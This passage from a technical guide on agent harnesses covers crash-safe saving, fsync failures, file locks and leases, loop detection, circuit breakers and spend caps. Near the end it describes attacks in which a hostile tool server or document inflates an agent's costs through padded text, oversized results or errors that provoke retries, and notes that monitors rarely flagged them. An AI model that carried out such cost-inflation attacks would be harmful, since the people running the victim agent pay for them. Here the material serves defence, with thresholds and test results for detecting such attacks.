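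These figures come from a deliberately pessimistic model of what file systems do. In models of actual file systems, 17 of the problems appeared on ext4 in its usual mode and 31 on Btrfs. The application versions are also over a decade old, so the counts are weak evidence about current releases. The kinds of mistake are still instructive. Several programs had careful code to repair their main data after a crash but did not handle garbage at the end of their logs, and many flushed a file without flushing its directory. ext4's protection for programs that rename without flushing would have fixed only three of the 60 problems.

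ALICE found nine vulnerabilities in Git, one of which could make all further commits to a repository fail after a crash. This matters for agents that treat every commit as a checkpoint. Git has since added settings that control what it flushes to disk, but a commit that exists on only one machine is still a weak backup, so it is safer to push it to another.

Pillai and colleagues note that crash safety would be fairly simple if programs flushed every change to disk in order, and that most programs don't because it is too slow. A database may handle thousands of changes a second, but an agent harness saves only a few kilobytes between model calls. It can therefore use the slow, simple method and avoid most of the complexity that caused trouble in the study.

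They also blame recovery code that rarely runs and is poorly tested. MongoDB's post recommends killing a worker in the middle of a task to see what it resumes and what it lost. Killing the harness a few hundred times during saves is a good test of the temporary file and the rename, but it can't test the flushes. The operating system keeps running and still holds the data, so a harness with no `fsync` would pass. Testing for a power cut requires a harsher method, such as resetting a virtual machine without warning.

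### When the flush itself fails

Sometimes `fsync` returns an error because the disk couldn't store the data. For 20 years, the PostgreSQL database responded by calling `fsync` again. After one storage fault, the second call returned success even though the data had not been stored, so PostgreSQL discarded log entries it still needed and lost data.

Rebello and colleagues made individual disk writes fail under three Linux file systems, ext4, XFS and Btrfs. All three marked the data in memory as saved even though the write had failed, so a second `fsync` had nothing left to write and reported success. On ext4 and XFS, the memory also kept the new contents while the disk held the old ones. A program that checked its work by reading the file back would see the new data until the system cleared that memory or restarted. Despair Labs' *fsync() after open() is an elaborate no-op* (2025) notes that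 nothing specifies what state the data is in after such an error.

The researchers then tested five data stores on a simulated file system that reproduced these behaviors, introducing one fault at a time while each program stored a single record. None of them handled every case. The version of Redis they tested reported to users that the data was safe without checking the result of `fsync`. By then, PostgreSQL had been changed to crash and rebuild from its log when `fsync` failed, and according to the PostgreSQL wiki's *Fsync Errors*, MySQL and MongoDB's storage engine made similar changes. Even this wasn't fully reliable, because after the restart PostgreSQL could read a log entry that was still in memory but had never reached the disk. The study shows which failures are possible, but a simulation with one fault per run can't show how common they are.

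A harness that saves through a temporary file is safer than these databases when the first `fsync` fails, because the old version is still intact. It should keep that version, discard the temporary file and halt. If it retries once, it has to write the data again to a new file, because repeating the `fsync` alone does not help. An error from the second `fsync`, after the rename, is harder to handle because the running system reads the new version, but a restart may bring back the old one. The harness should treat the result of that save as unknown and halt.

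In one tested configuration, ext4 also writes file contents to its journal, which isn't the default. The first `fsync` can then succeed, and only the next one on that file reports the failure. A harness that creates a new file for every save never makes that second call, so it would detect the damage only through a checksum when it next reads the file.

### What an atomic write leaves unsolved

An atomic write protects one version of one file. If two runs read the same ledger, add their own costs and save it, the second save erases the first run's costs even when both writes succeed. The harness therefore also needs a lock.

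It also can't keep two files consistent. Suppose the agent finishes a task that cost $2, and the harness saves the task list and then the ledger. A crash between the two saves leaves the task marked as done and the $2 unrecorded. Saving the ledger first protects the budget, but a crash before the second save leaves the finished task marked as open, and the agent may do it again. Both files are intact in either case, so checking them separately doesn't reveal the mismatch. Putting both records in one file or one database transaction prevents it. MongoDB's post reports that agents in production usually keep such records in separate stores with no shared transaction, so a crash between any two writes can leave them inconsistent.

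Nor can any method of saving undo what the agent has done elsewhere, such as emailing an invoice just before the crash.

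## Locks that keep two runs from changing the same state

The hourly agent's nine o'clock run is still going when the ten o'clock run starts. Both runs read $19.20 from the spending ledger, and each is about to make a call that costs $0.60. Each harness adds the two figures, gets $19.80, which is under the $20 cap, and makes the call. Each then saves $19.80. The agent has now spent $20.40, but the ledger shows $19.80, a figure that would pass every format and plausibility check.

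Engineers call this a lost update, and the error grows with the number of runs. If ten runs did this at once, as can happen when an agent starts several sub-agents on one budget, the true total would be $25.20, but the ledger would still show $19.80.

A lock prevents this if each run holds it from before the read until after the save. Locking only the save isn't enough, because the runs would then write the same wrong figure one after the other. For the hourly agent, the simplest arrangement is one lock for the whole run. The harness takes the lock before it reads any state and holds it until it exits, so the ten o'clock run finds the lock taken and stops. A system that needs several runs at once has to lock each update separately, for a few milliseconds each.

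How reliable a lock has to be depends on what happens when it fails. Kleppmann (2016), writing about locks shared between machines, separates locks that save effort from locks that protect data. A lock that usually works is enough if a failure only means that two machines do the same work and the bill rises by five cents, but the lock has to work every time if a failure would corrupt a file.

With agents, even duplicated work can be expensive. In *I Ran 3 Claude Code Sessions in Parallel for 8 Hours*, Imoto describes giving each session its own Git worktree, a separate working copy of the code. But the sessions still shared memory files, and twice one session silently overwrote what another had saved. Redoing work that already existed in another worktree cost about $47.

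### Three kinds of lock for one machine

The oldest method is a lock file, whose existence means that a run is in progress. If a program checks for the file and then creates it in a separate step, two runs can both find no file and proceed. Exclusive creation prevents this by checking and creating in one step. On Linux, a program does this by opening the file with the flags `O_CREAT` and `O_EXCL`. According to the Debian manual page, the call fails if the file already exists, so only one run can succeed. That run writes its process number into the file to show which run holds the lock, and deletes the file when it finishes. If it crashes first, the file stays behind as a stale lock.

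An operating-system lock doesn't have this problem. The harness opens a permanent file and locks it with a system call, such as `flock` on Linux. The system tracks the lock and releases it when the process ends, even if the process crashed. Nobody should delete the file, because one run could then hold a lock on the deleted file while another created and locked a new file with the same name.

These locks are advisory, according to Arch Linux's *flock(2)*, so any process with permission to write to the file can ignore them. A shell command that the agent runs can still edit the ledger. A child process can also inherit the lock, so a background server started by the agent may keep it after the harness has exited. Programs launched by Python don't inherit the lock by default. On a network file system, an administrator can configure the locks to apply only locally, which lets two machines lock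 the same file at the same time.

A database can combine the lock with the budget check. With the ledger in SQLite and amounts in cents, one statement is enough:

```
UPDATE ledger
SET    spent = spent + 60
WHERE  day = '2026-12-05' AND spent + 60 <= 2000
```

SQLite allows only one writer at a time, so the two runs' statements execute in turn. The first changes 1920 to 1980. The second then changes nothing, because 1980 + 60 is more than 2000. The harness makes the call only if the database reports one changed row. If the update needs several statements, the harness should start the transaction with `BEGIN IMMEDIATE`, which takes the write lock before the first read.

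A transaction should finish in milliseconds, but a model call can take minutes, so the harness has to charge an estimated cost before the call and correct it afterwards. The statement protects only the money. To keep two runs from picking the same task, the harness has to claim the task in the same way, by changing its status from "open" to "taken" and checking that one row changed.

### Leases, and how storage can reject a late writer

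When runs are on different machines, no single operating system can release a dead run's lock. The usual answer is a lease, a lock that expires after a set time unless its holder renews it. Kleppmann considers a time limit always a good idea, since otherwise a crashed program could hold the lock forever. But a lease can also expire while its holder is alive:

1. Run A takes a lease for 60 seconds and reads the ledger.
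2. Run A freezes for two minutes.
3. The lease expires. Run B takes a new one, reads the ledger and saves its own changes.
4. Run A resumes where it stopped and saves its old figures over run B's.

Kleppmann lists several things that can freeze a program, including slow disks, overloaded processors, stray signals that suspend a process, and garbage collection (automatic memory cleanup), which has sometimes lasted several minutes. Closing a laptop's lid can also freeze the programs running on it. Even if the program keeps running, the network can delay a write after the program has sent it. In one incident at GitHub, packets arrived about 90 seconds late. HBase, a distributed database, once had a bug that let a program write after its lock had expired.

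Checking the lease just before saving doesn't fully solve the problem, because the program can freeze between the check and the save. etcd, a data store that many systems use for locks, comes with a similar warning that leases alone generally can't guarantee exclusive access.

The solution is for the storage to check a fencing token on each write. The lock service issues this token, a number that always increases, each time it grants the lease. In Kleppmann's example, client 1 gets token 33 and freezes. Client 2 then gets token 34 and writes to the storage, which records 34 as the highest token so far. When client 1 resumes and sends its write with token 33, the storage rejects it because 33 is lower than 34.

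One gap remains if client 2 has read the data but not yet written anything. The storage hasn't received token 34, so it accepts the late write with token 33, and client 2 then overwrites that write with values based on its earlier read. Each new holder should close this gap by registering its token with the storage before reading.

A plain file can't reject a write, so fencing needs a database or another service that compares tokens. A ledger in a database can store the highest token beside the total and apply an update only if the run's token is at least that high. Fencing doesn't protect actions in services that don't check tokens, such as an email provider, so a run that resumes after its lease has expired can still send an invoice that another run has already sent.

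Kleppmann's essay is a critique of Redlock, an algorithm that takes leases on a majority of a set of servers (typically five) running the Redis data store. Redlock identifies each holder by a random value, which doesn't show which of two holders is newer. It also depends on clocks. If one server's clock jumps forward, the lease there ends early, and a second client can take leases on a majority while the first is still working. The next day, antirez (2016), who designed Redlock to replace weaker arrangements such as a single Redis server, published a rebuttal. Kleppmann said it made some good points but kept his conclusions.

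None of this machinery is necessary for an agent that runs on one computer, where an operating-system lock is both simpler and safer.

### Telling a dead owner from a slow one

Many agent tools use lock files anyway, and then have to check whether a leftover file still belongs to an active run. Mistaking an abandoned lock for an active one keeps the agent stopped for no reason, while the opposite mistake lets two runs change the same state.

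Checking a lock's age is the easiest way to decide whether it has been abandoned, but also the worst. If the hourly agent's harness ignores any lock more than an hour old, a run that takes 61 minutes loses its lock while it is still working, and the next run starts beside it. A limit of 24 hours makes this unlikely, but then a run that crashes soon after starting blocks the next 23 runs. Agent runs vary so much in length that no limit suits all of them.

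The process number is better evidence. The harness reads it from the lock file and checks whether the operating system has a process with that number. If it doesn't, the owner is no longer running. If it does, the process may be a different program, because operating systems reuse the numbers, so a harness should never kill the supposed owner on this evidence. Apache's *YARN 3678*, a bug report for a system that runs jobs on clusters of machines, describes how cleanup code could read an old process number from a file and kill whatever program had since received it. The reporter suspected that this had killed one of their own servers.

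On an ordinary machine, a new process rarely gets the number recorded in an old lock file, but in a container this is common. Each container numbers its own processes from 1 and starts the same programs in the same order. ClawKit's *Fix Gateway Lock Timeout*, a third-party guide to OpenClaw, describes how this can block the gateway, OpenClaw's long-running server. The gateway starts as process 42 and writes 42 into its lock file. Someone restarts the container, which kills the gateway but leaves the file on permanent storage. The new gateway also starts as process 42, reads the file, finds that process 42 is running and waits for it to release the lock. Since process 42 is now the new gateway itself, the lock is never released, and the gateway times out after 5 to 10 seconds.

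The lock file records its owner's process number and start time. If the process that now has that number started at a different time, the owner has exited and its number has been reused. According to ClawKit, OpenClaw added this check in version 2026.1.23, along with a comparison of the command that launched the process.

| A lock counts as stale if | Can a live owner lose its lock? | Can a dead owner's lock remain? |
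|---|---|---|
| It is older than a limit | Yes, if the run outlasts the limit | Yes, until the limit passes |
| No process has the recorded number | Only across containers or machines | Yes, if another process has the number |
| No process has the recorded number and start time | Only across containers or machines | Almost never |

The exception in the middle column occurs when two containers share one storage volume. A process in one container usually can't see processes in the other, so it concludes that a lock's owner there is dead even when it is still running. An operating-system lock generally works if both containers are on the same machine, because they share its kernel, the core of the operating system.

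ClawKit's workaround for older versions is to delete all lock files whenever the container starts. This is safe only if no other container uses the same volume, and the guide warns that removing the lock of a running gateway can corrupt data.

Clearing a stale lock creates another race. Suppose runs A and B both check the lock and find it stale. A deletes it and creates its own. B, which checked before A replaced the lock, then deletes A's new lock and creates another, so both runs proceed. The harness can prevent this by holding an operating-system lock on a second file during the cleanup and rechecking the lock file's contents before deleting it. An ordinary release needs a similar check, so that a run deletes only its own lock.

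Leftover locks still caused trouble in OpenClaw after the check was improved. *Multi-instance session lock timeout causes slow or missing replies*, by bluebirdback, describes stale lock files on several containerized gateways running a later version, 2026.2.27, after interrupted and overlapping test runs. Each lock protected a single conversation. Agent calls timed out after 10 seconds, and users got slow replies or none.

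The blogger buildwithjz had the opposite problem, a live gateway that the supervisor had lost track of. After an upgrade, the gateway had started a child process to do the work, and the parent had later exited. When the blogger asked for a restart, the supervisor sent its stop signal to the exited parent, so the child kept running and held on to the network port that the new gateway needed. Refusing to start a second gateway was correct here, even though the first appeared to have stopped according to the supervisor's records.

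### OpenClaw's rule

OpenClaw's *Gateway lock* describes a newer design that combines several of these methods. Before a gateway opens its network port, it must create an ownership file using an operation that fails if the file already exists. The file's name is based on the location of the state database, so two gateways that would share a database try to create the same file even if their settings and ports differ. Maintenance commands and agents that run without the gateway also try to create this file.

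A new process can take over the file only if the recorded owner is dead or its process number now belongs to a process with a different start identity. According to the documentation, "Age alone never revokes a live owner, and unreadable ownership remains a refusal." The second clause applies when a crash between creating the file and recording its owner leaves the file empty.

This rule also removes the danger Kleppmann describes. A gateway that freezes for ten minutes is still alive, so it still owns the state when it resumes, and no other gateway has written to it in the meantime. OpenClaw also rechecks ownership before every write, while reads can rely on a check made less than a second earlier.

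The drawback is that a gateway that hangs without exiting can block its replacement indefinitely. A new gateway waits up to five minutes for the owner to release the lock, then exits with an error. A new gateway started by a supervisor first checks whether the existing one is healthy and, if so, leaves it running. If the existing gateway never becomes healthy, the new one fails after a limited time without taking over, so a person has to find and stop the hung process.

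The `OPENCLAW_ALLOW_MULTI_GATEWAY` setting permits more than one gateway on a machine, but each gateway must still have its own state directory.

### Claude Code's settings file

Claude Code keeps its global settings in one file, `.claude.json`, and many people run several sessions at once. In the release notes for version 2.1.59, dated February 26, 2026, Anthropic (2026) reports fixing a bug where simultaneous sessions could corrupt the file and erase the user's login.

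The same release, 2.1.59, brought a new problem on Windows, where sessions competed heavily to write the file, according to IsDown's *Claude Code showing "JSON Parse error"* (2026), a copy of Anthropic's status posts. Users saw the message "JSON Parse error: Unexpected EOF", which means the file ended before its contents were complete. An atomic write never exposes a half-finished file, so the message suggests at least some writes went directly into the existing file. Anthropic's notes don't link the new bug to the repair in that release, though the timing makes a link plausible.

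Anthropic released a fix in version 2.1.61 less than three hours after announcing the bug. It then monitored the rate of corrupted files before declaring the incident over, because the failure was random and depended on the user's machine. This was sensible because two sessions may run side by side for days before their writes collide, so a few manual tests may pass even if the fix doesn't work.

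Similar bugs affected other shared files. Version 2.1.71, released on March 7, fixed the loss of plugin installations when several instances ran at once. It also fixed a bug in which two copies of a conversation shared one plan file, so edits in one overwrote the other's. Four days later, version 2.1.73 fixed the loss of command output when several sessions worked in the same project folder. Separate worktrees still share some state, because version 2.1.63 made project settings and automatic memory common to all worktrees of a repository. Anyone who adds a lock to an agent system therefore needs to identify everything its runs share, which often includes more than the files they are meant to edit.

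### Wait, refuse or write anyway

A run that finds the lock taken can wait for it, give up, or go ahead without it. Waiting suits short updates, because if every holder needs the lock for only a few milliseconds, a run that waits up to five seconds will almost always get it. The run then has to read the state again, since anything it read before waiting may be out of date.

Waiting works badly when the lock covers a whole run. If the nine o'clock run takes until one, the ten, eleven and twelve o'clock runs will all wait, then go one after another through tasks that a single run could have handled. The hourly agent should instead refuse to start, log the reason and leave the work to the next scheduled run. It shouldn't write a halt record, because a busy lock is a normal condition that clears by itself. Several refusals in a row should raise an alert, since the run holding the lock may be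 hung. A halt record makes sense for an unreadable lock file, which may never clear without help.

A run that times out waiting for the lock and writes anyway fails open. Timeouts are most likely when many runs are competing for the file, which is also when an unlocked write is most likely to erase another run's write. Writing without the lock is tolerable only for data that nobody would miss, such as a cache. A harness can also do it by accident, if it continues after the locking function returns an error. If the disk is full, for example, the harness can't create a lock file, and it should stop just as it would if another run held the lock.

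The harness can refuse an action only before the agent takes it. Once a model call has finished, dropping the record because the ledger is locked would hide money already spent. If the wait for the lock times out at that point, the harness can save the cost in a new file with a unique name, which no other run will overwrite, and stop. The next run to get the lock adds that cost to the ledger before it checks the budget, then deletes the file. Storing the file's name with the ledger entry is one way to avoid counting the same cost twice.

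## How agent runs get out of hand, and the limits that catch loops

A run can waste money by repeating something that doesn't work, even when its records are sound and its lock is undisputed. A spend cap will eventually stop it, but only after it has used up money meant for other tasks. Harnesses therefore also look for earlier signs of trouble, such as too many steps, repeated calls or a conversation that grows too fast.

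### What users have reported

For *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) searched the issue trackers of 21 open-source projects for reports of agents that overspent, using terms such as "budget", "infinite loop" and "runaway". Each project had at least 1,000 GitHub stars and either a budget setting or an issue about runaway costs. Khan kept 110 of 167 candidates, each of which reported a loss, described a specific mechanism or included a maintainer's acknowledgment of the problem. Khan counts 63 as confirmed overruns. The rest are gaps that maintainers acknowledged (28), requests for budget features (14) and borderline cases (5).

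Khan then sorted all 110 entries by cause:

| Cause | Entries | Frameworks affected |
|---|---|---|
| Retry loops | 27 | 12 |
| Costs that the software hides or misreports | 22 | 9 |
| Conversations or prompts that keep growing | 13 | 7 |
| Growth in stored data | 13 | 5 |
| No budget feature | 12 | 6 |
| Sub-agents that overspend a shared budget | 11 | 6 |
| Provider settings that the software silently ignores | 6 | 3 |
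| Images and other media that inflate the prompt | 6 | 2 |

One Claude Code user spent $235 in four days because of a loop in compaction, the step in which the harness replaces a long conversation with a summary to fit the model's limit. A second Claude Code report in the catalog refers to at least ten others with the same symptoms. The largest loss was about $2,150, also for a single user. Developers fixed several of the bugs within two days of the report, but users had already lost money by then.

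The catalog shows that overruns recur across independent projects. It can't show how common they are, because Khan chose the projects partly for having them. A separate check of 20 popular agent projects, chosen without using cost keywords, found possible cases in 12, but only one person classified those cases.

The causes assigned to the entries are less certain than the reports themselves. When a second person independently sorted the 110 entries by cause, the two sorters agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.44, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They agreed well on hidden costs and on media but much less on the other causes, so the exact ranking is not very reliable. The 27 entries sorted as retry loops also include some that aren't confirmed overruns.

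### Why a long loop costs so much

Each step resends the whole conversation, so a run that starts with a prompt of *p* tokens and adds *k* tokens per step sends *p* + *k*(*n* − 1) tokens at step *n*. The total input over *n* steps is:

*np* + *kn*(*n* − 1)/2

*Persistent Billable State* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula for tool results that stay in the conversation. With *p* = 5,000 and *k* = 2,000, 50 steps use 2.7 million input tokens and 100 steps use 10.4 million, so doubling the length almost quadruples the total. At an illustrative $3 per million input tokens, and ignoring output, the two runs would cost $8.10 and $31.20. The hourly agent would pass its $20 daily cap at step 80.

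The same mistake therefore costs more late in a run. In this example, a loop that a detector catches only after ten wasted steps costs 42 cents if it starts at step 1 and $5.82 if it starts at step 91.

Many providers discount repeated text through prompt caching. If cached text costs a tenth of the normal price and the cache always works, the 50-step run costs $1.09 and the 100-step run $3.67, so doubling the length still more than triples the bill. Caches don't always work, though. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, caching cut costs by 50.2% with one provider and by 0.9% with another, where only 2% of the input came from the cache.

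Compaction also interrupts the growth, though most sessions never reach it. SyFI TraceLab, which analyzes records of coding-agent sessions, found at least one compaction in 4.4% of 5,319 Claude Code sessions and 17.4% of 2,739 Codex sessions.

A harness can slow the growth earlier by shortening old tool results. Zhang and colleagues compared keeping the full text, deleting it, and replacing it with short summaries made by fixed rules. On tasks where tool results repeated the important facts, keeping the full text raised the average cost by 21% to 36% over the alternatives. On tasks that needed earlier results, agents with summaries succeeded in 10 of 12 cases with one provider and 11 of 12 with another, while agents whose old results were deleted succeeded in 2 of 12 with each.

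### Loops that no limit covers

Most agent frameworks, the libraries that developers build harnesses from, have a setting that limits the number of steps, but it helps only if it covers the loop that fails to stop. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for what they call infinite agentic loops. In such a loop, results keep leading to further model calls, tool calls or other agents, and no effective condition ends the cycle. The loop may still end if the model happens to give a suitable answer, but the code doesn't guarantee it.

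The researchers wrote a program that examines source code without running it. It traces the paths by which a result can trigger another call, then checks whether a limit covers each path. It flagged 340 candidates in 6,549 Python agent projects, which a language model narrowed to 74. After reading the code, the researchers confirmed 68 loops in 47 projects. Retries without a limit accounted for 17, repeated tool calls for 16 and conversations between agents for 14. Of the 68 loops, 65 could run up an unlimited bill for model calls.

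One of the confirmed loops was in a virtual assistant published by NVIDIA. If the model returned an empty reply, the code added a message asking for real output and called the model again, with no limit on attempts. Each retry made the conversation longer. In another project, LiteRAG, a planner called the model repeatedly until it got a plan it could parse and accept, and discarded the parsing errors. Both loops end quickly when the model returns a usable reply, so ordinary tests would probably pass.

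A limit can also be in the wrong place. Hou and colleagues describe an agent with a turn limit inside a larger loop, where an evaluator keeps rejecting the agent's work and restarting the agent, which resets its limit each time. Even if every loop has a limit, the limits multiply. An agent limited to 25 steps, with 10 rounds of evaluation and 3 attempts at each round, can make 750 model calls.

A single counter for the whole run avoids this, provided that every model call in every loop adds to it. Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026) apply a similar rule to tokens in *Bounded Autonomy*. Each subtask gets its ordinary allowance once, and the agent can't renew it by retrying, restarting or renaming the subtask.

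The 47 projects are 0.7% of those examined, but the share with wasteful loops is probably higher. The researchers found seven loops that their program had missed, and they excluded cases that source code can't reveal, such as an agent that stays within its limits but makes no progress. However, they confirmed the loops by reading code, which shows that a runaway is possible but not that one has happened.

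### Step limits and time limits

A step limit ends the run after a fixed number of steps. It takes little code and requires no judgment about what the agent is doing, so it makes a good last resort. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 50 steps as an example.

It is hard to choose the right turn limit. One of the limits that Zhang and colleagues tested allowed five consecutive turns with tool calls. It interrupted all 60 of their legitimate workflows at turn six, because each needed 8 to 12 steps. *TokenEconomizer* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined 60 coding tasks from six software projects. In one project, failed runs took 45 turns and successful runs took 20, so a limit in between would have worked well. In another, failed runs took 36 turns and successful runs took 31, which leaves little room for a limit.

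A step limit is also a poor substitute for a spend cap. In the earlier example, 29 steps cost $2.87 when each step adds 2,000 tokens, but $5.31 when each adds 4,000. In Khan's experiments, spending under step limits reached as much as 1,395% of a dollar cap.

A time limit can catch a tool or model call that never returns. A step limit can't, because the step count stays the same while the harness waits. But if the harness checks the clock only between steps, a hung call will keep it from reaching the next check. Each call therefore needs its own timeout, and a separate timer or the supervisor should enforce the deadline for the whole run.

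Running time is a poor guide to cost. An agent that waits 40 minutes for a test suite spends nothing on model calls during that time. If each call takes five seconds, the looping agent in the example spends more than $20 in under seven minutes.

### Detecting repeated calls

A harness can recognize many loops by comparing each tool call with earlier ones. The terminal coding agent described in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) turns each call's tool name and arguments into a short fingerprint, called a hash, and keeps the 20 most recent hashes. Its developers added this check after seeing agents repeatedly try to read a file that didn't exist. It catches such loops within three repetitions, much sooner than the agent's existing limits did.

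Loops are fairly common in agent runs, both with and without exact repetition of a call. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) found that an agent made the same call at least three times in a row in 12.4% of test runs with one model and 28.9% with another. The second model also repeated its reasoning almost word for word from one step to the next in 55.3% of runs. So in at least a quarter of its runs, the agent repeated its reasoning but never made the same call three times in a row.

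An exact comparison treats two calls as different if their arguments differ at all. The harness in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) reacts to five identical calls in a row, and a call with different arguments resets the count. This is right when the agent is reading the next page of a long file, but a new timestamp or a reworded search also resets the count, even if the agent learns nothing from it.

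Alternating between two failed attempts also resets it. *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing* (2026) describes this pattern in Gemma, an open model. When writing programs in the language OCaml, Gemma often switched back and forth between two or three broken versions.

A window of recent calls catches this pattern because the matches don't have to be consecutive. However, an agent fixing a bug may have good reason to run the same test command after every edit, and the window will count those calls as repeats. To avoid this, the harness can compare results as well as calls, and count a call as a repeat only when both match.

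Stopping at the first sign of repetition can also end a run that would have succeeded. On one OCaml task, Gemma got stuck 14 times and spent turns 8 to 14 resubmitting two earlier attempts. It then identified the error, and its program passed every test. A limit of three repetitions would have ended the run before Gemma found the error.

### Detecting a lack of progress

A no-progress detector checks whether the agent's actions are changing anything. The one in *Same Model, Different Harness* (2026) applies fixed rules to the record of the run. It checks for a command that fails again in the same way, an error that keeps returning, or an agent that keeps reading the same material without making an edit. It makes no model calls, so it adds no tokens, and the same record always produces the same decision.

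The harness needs a definition of progress that it can check itself. If any changed file counts, an agent that keeps making and reversing an edit appears to progress forever. Counting only finished work makes an agent appear stuck while it reads 30 documents before writing a report. The design by Chen and colleagues uses outside records, such as the status of an order or a transaction, rather than the agent's claims. The hourly agent's harness could likewise check whether an invoice has appeared in the accounting system.

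A repeated error alone is weak evidence that a run will fail. In the 60 coding runs that Li and colleagues examined, 9 of the 10 failed runs repeated an earlier error, but so did 36 of the 50 successful ones. A rule that stopped every run at its first repeated error would therefore have ended most of the successful runs too. It would have avoided 51% of all spending, but more than half of that spending was in runs that went on to succeed.

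The type of error can help determine whether to retry. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) distinguishes agents that give up before trying to recover from those that persist after the evidence shows that they need outside help. A Git command that fails once may work on the next attempt. If the disk is read-only, repeating the write won't help, and the agent should report the problem. A harness can therefore allow a few retries after a timeout but hardly any after a permission error.

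### Warning the model before stopping the run

Because these signals produce false alarms, many harnesses first send the agent a message pointing out the repetition. *RADAgent* (2026), a system that uses open models to run DNA-sequencing analyses, sent such a message 14 times in six sessions. The loop ended in 12 cases, and in the other two the agent continued until it reached a fixed limit on calls.

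That is a small sample from one system, but the two exceptions show why a warning can't replace a hard limit. A harness that only sends warnings fails open when the model doesn't act on them.

Li and colleagues use a controller that can warn an agent or end its run. Simple rules flag a run that repeats errors or is unusually long for the project. A second model then uses a summary of recent actions to classify whether the agent is stuck. If it is, the controller tells the agent to try something else. If the pattern returns and the second model again classifies the agent as stuck, the controller ends the run. A separate rule stops very long runs that show several signs of stalling at once, regardless of the second model's output.

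This guard reduced average costs by 7.1% with one Claude model and 5.4% with another. The share of tasks solved rose from 74.7% to 76.2% with the first model but fell from 74.0% to 72.6% with the second, so the effect on quality is unclear. The controller learned normal run lengths from runs that the benchmark had marked as successful, and an operator would need another way to identify them.

### Circuit breakers

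A circuit breaker blocks further calls after a set pattern of failures, such as five errors in a row from the same service. The terms come from electrical wiring, so a closed breaker lets calls through and an open one blocks them. This can be confusing, because a system that fails closed does so by opening its breaker. Many breakers later allow a single trial call and close again if it succeeds.

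Breakers are especially useful for failures that continue from one run to the next. Suppose the hourly agent gets stuck on the same task every time it wakes, and a step limit ends each run at $2.87. Every run stays within its limit, but the agent still reaches its $20 cap during the seventh run. A breaker for each task could set the stuck task aside after two failed runs, at a cost of $5.74, and leave the rest for other work. The harness has to save the failure count to disk, as it does with a halt record.

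A breaker's main weakness is that it reacts only to the pattern its designer chose, and an expensive loop may contain no errors. Claude Code has a breaker for one such case. According to Anthropic's documentation, a large file or tool output can fill the conversation again immediately after a successful compaction. If this happens several times in a row, Claude Code stops retrying and reports "Autocompact is thrashing". A breaker that counted only failed compactions would not open, because each compaction succeeds. The documentation tells the user how to recover, such as by having the agent read the file in smaller pieces.

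### When a tool inflates the bill on purpose

Someone who controls a tool, document or website that the agent uses can also cause these problems deliberately. Chen and colleagues describe three general methods: adding useless text that stays in the conversation, returning very large results, and returning errors that lead the agent to keep retrying. The attacker doesn't need the victim's password or access to the victim's computer, because the victim's harness makes the calls and the victim pays for them.

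An agent can overspend and still finish its task, so a correct result is not evidence that the run cost what it should have. *Beyond Max Tokens* (2026) tested malicious tool servers that prolonged an agent's tool use while it still produced correct answers. Filters and monitors rarely flagged the attack.

Zhang and colleagues measured the effect in 243 runs with six model families. In the most extreme session, the total input was 14,293 times the size of the first call. That ratio exaggerates the harm, because some sessions began with very short prompts, and even a harmless session reached 209. Costs are easier to interpret. The most expensive attack session they could price cost $3.40, while the most expensive harmless one cost 2.5 cents.

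Their growth test compares the size of each prompt with the one before. If the prompt has grown by *g* tokens since the last call, and the first prompt had *p* tokens, the test stops the run when either condition holds:

- *g* is greater than a fixed limit *A*
- *g* is greater than *R* × *p*, and also greater than 2,000

The researchers tested three settings. The last two columns show how much growth in one step each setting allows.

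| Setting | *A* | *R* | First prompt of 1,000 tokens | First prompt of 5,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 5,000 | 2 | 2,000 | 5,000 |
| Moderate | 10,000 | 3 | 3,000 | 10,000 |
| Relaxed | 50,000 | 10 | 10,000 | 50,000 |

They combined this test with limits on prompt size, tool calls and spending, then replayed 41 recorded attacks. The combination stopped all 41 under each of the three settings. The growth test usually triggered first. Without it, five of the six types of attack continued until turns 4 to 6 instead of stopping at turn 2 or 3, and cost 4 to 15 times as much. The call that reveals the growth still costs money, because the test stops only the next one.

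On harmless tasks, the moderate setting raised 2 false alarms in 1,050 runs, both after very short first prompts. But those runs averaged only about three turns. A coding agent that opens one long file can easily add more than 10,000 tokens in a step, so the rate could be much higher in real use.

A simpler rule, which caps the prompt at 20,000 tokens, also stopped the six attacks used for comparison and raised no false alarms. It took 4.7 turns on average to stop an attack, while a slightly adjusted growth test took 2.3. But the cap would stop the earlier example run at its ninth step, when its prompt reaches 21,000 tokens.

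A run still needs a spend cap, even with the growth test and the other detectors. The example run adds 2,000 tokens at every step, which is within even the strict setting, and still uses 10.4 million tokens in 100 steps. An attacker who knows the threshold can stay just below it. When the researchers tested such slow attacks, the other three limits stopped the run.

Zhang and colleagues also tried to make their limits less disruptive to long tasks by applying the limit on consecutive tool calls only when the conversation was growing abnormally. The new rule interrupted none of the 60 legitimate workflows, and the combination still stopped all 41 attacks.

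In a separate experiment, the researchers replaced a fixed limit of 10 cents per run with one that rose to 13 and then 16 cents as the harness verified that the agent had reached set milestones. Agents completed 22 of 24 tasks under the rising limit and 13 of 24 under the fixed one. Some of the improvement may come from the extra money, because the rising limit allowed up to 60% more spending and the researchers didn't test a fixed limit of 16 cents. But the rising limit stops a run stuck in a loop before the first milestone at 10 cents, while a fixed limit of 16 cents would let it spend 6 cents more.

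## Spend caps: reserving and settling the cost of each call

The simplest way to enforce a spend cap is to add up the provider's charges after each call and stop once the total reaches the cap. This lets through one call too many, because the harness receives the cost of a call only after the agent has made it. Even services that stream a reply piece by piece report total usage at the end, as Ye and Tan explain in *Agent Contracts* (2026). In one of their tests, a monitor halted an agent with a 40,000-token budget only after the agent had used 56,000 tokens.

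The overshoot can be almost as large as the most expensive call the agent can make. If the hourly agent has spent $19.99 of its $20 and then makes a 25-cent call, it ends the day at $20.24. A daily overshoot of 24 cents is tolerable, but calls get more expensive as a conversation grows, and if ten sub-agents share the budget, all ten can have a call in progress when the total passes the cap.

### Reserving the most a call could cost

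A stricter harness deducts the maximum cost of each call from the budget before sending it. It can calculate this maximum because it has the whole prompt and sets the limit on the length of the reply. When the reply arrives, the harness replaces the reserved amount with the actual cost.

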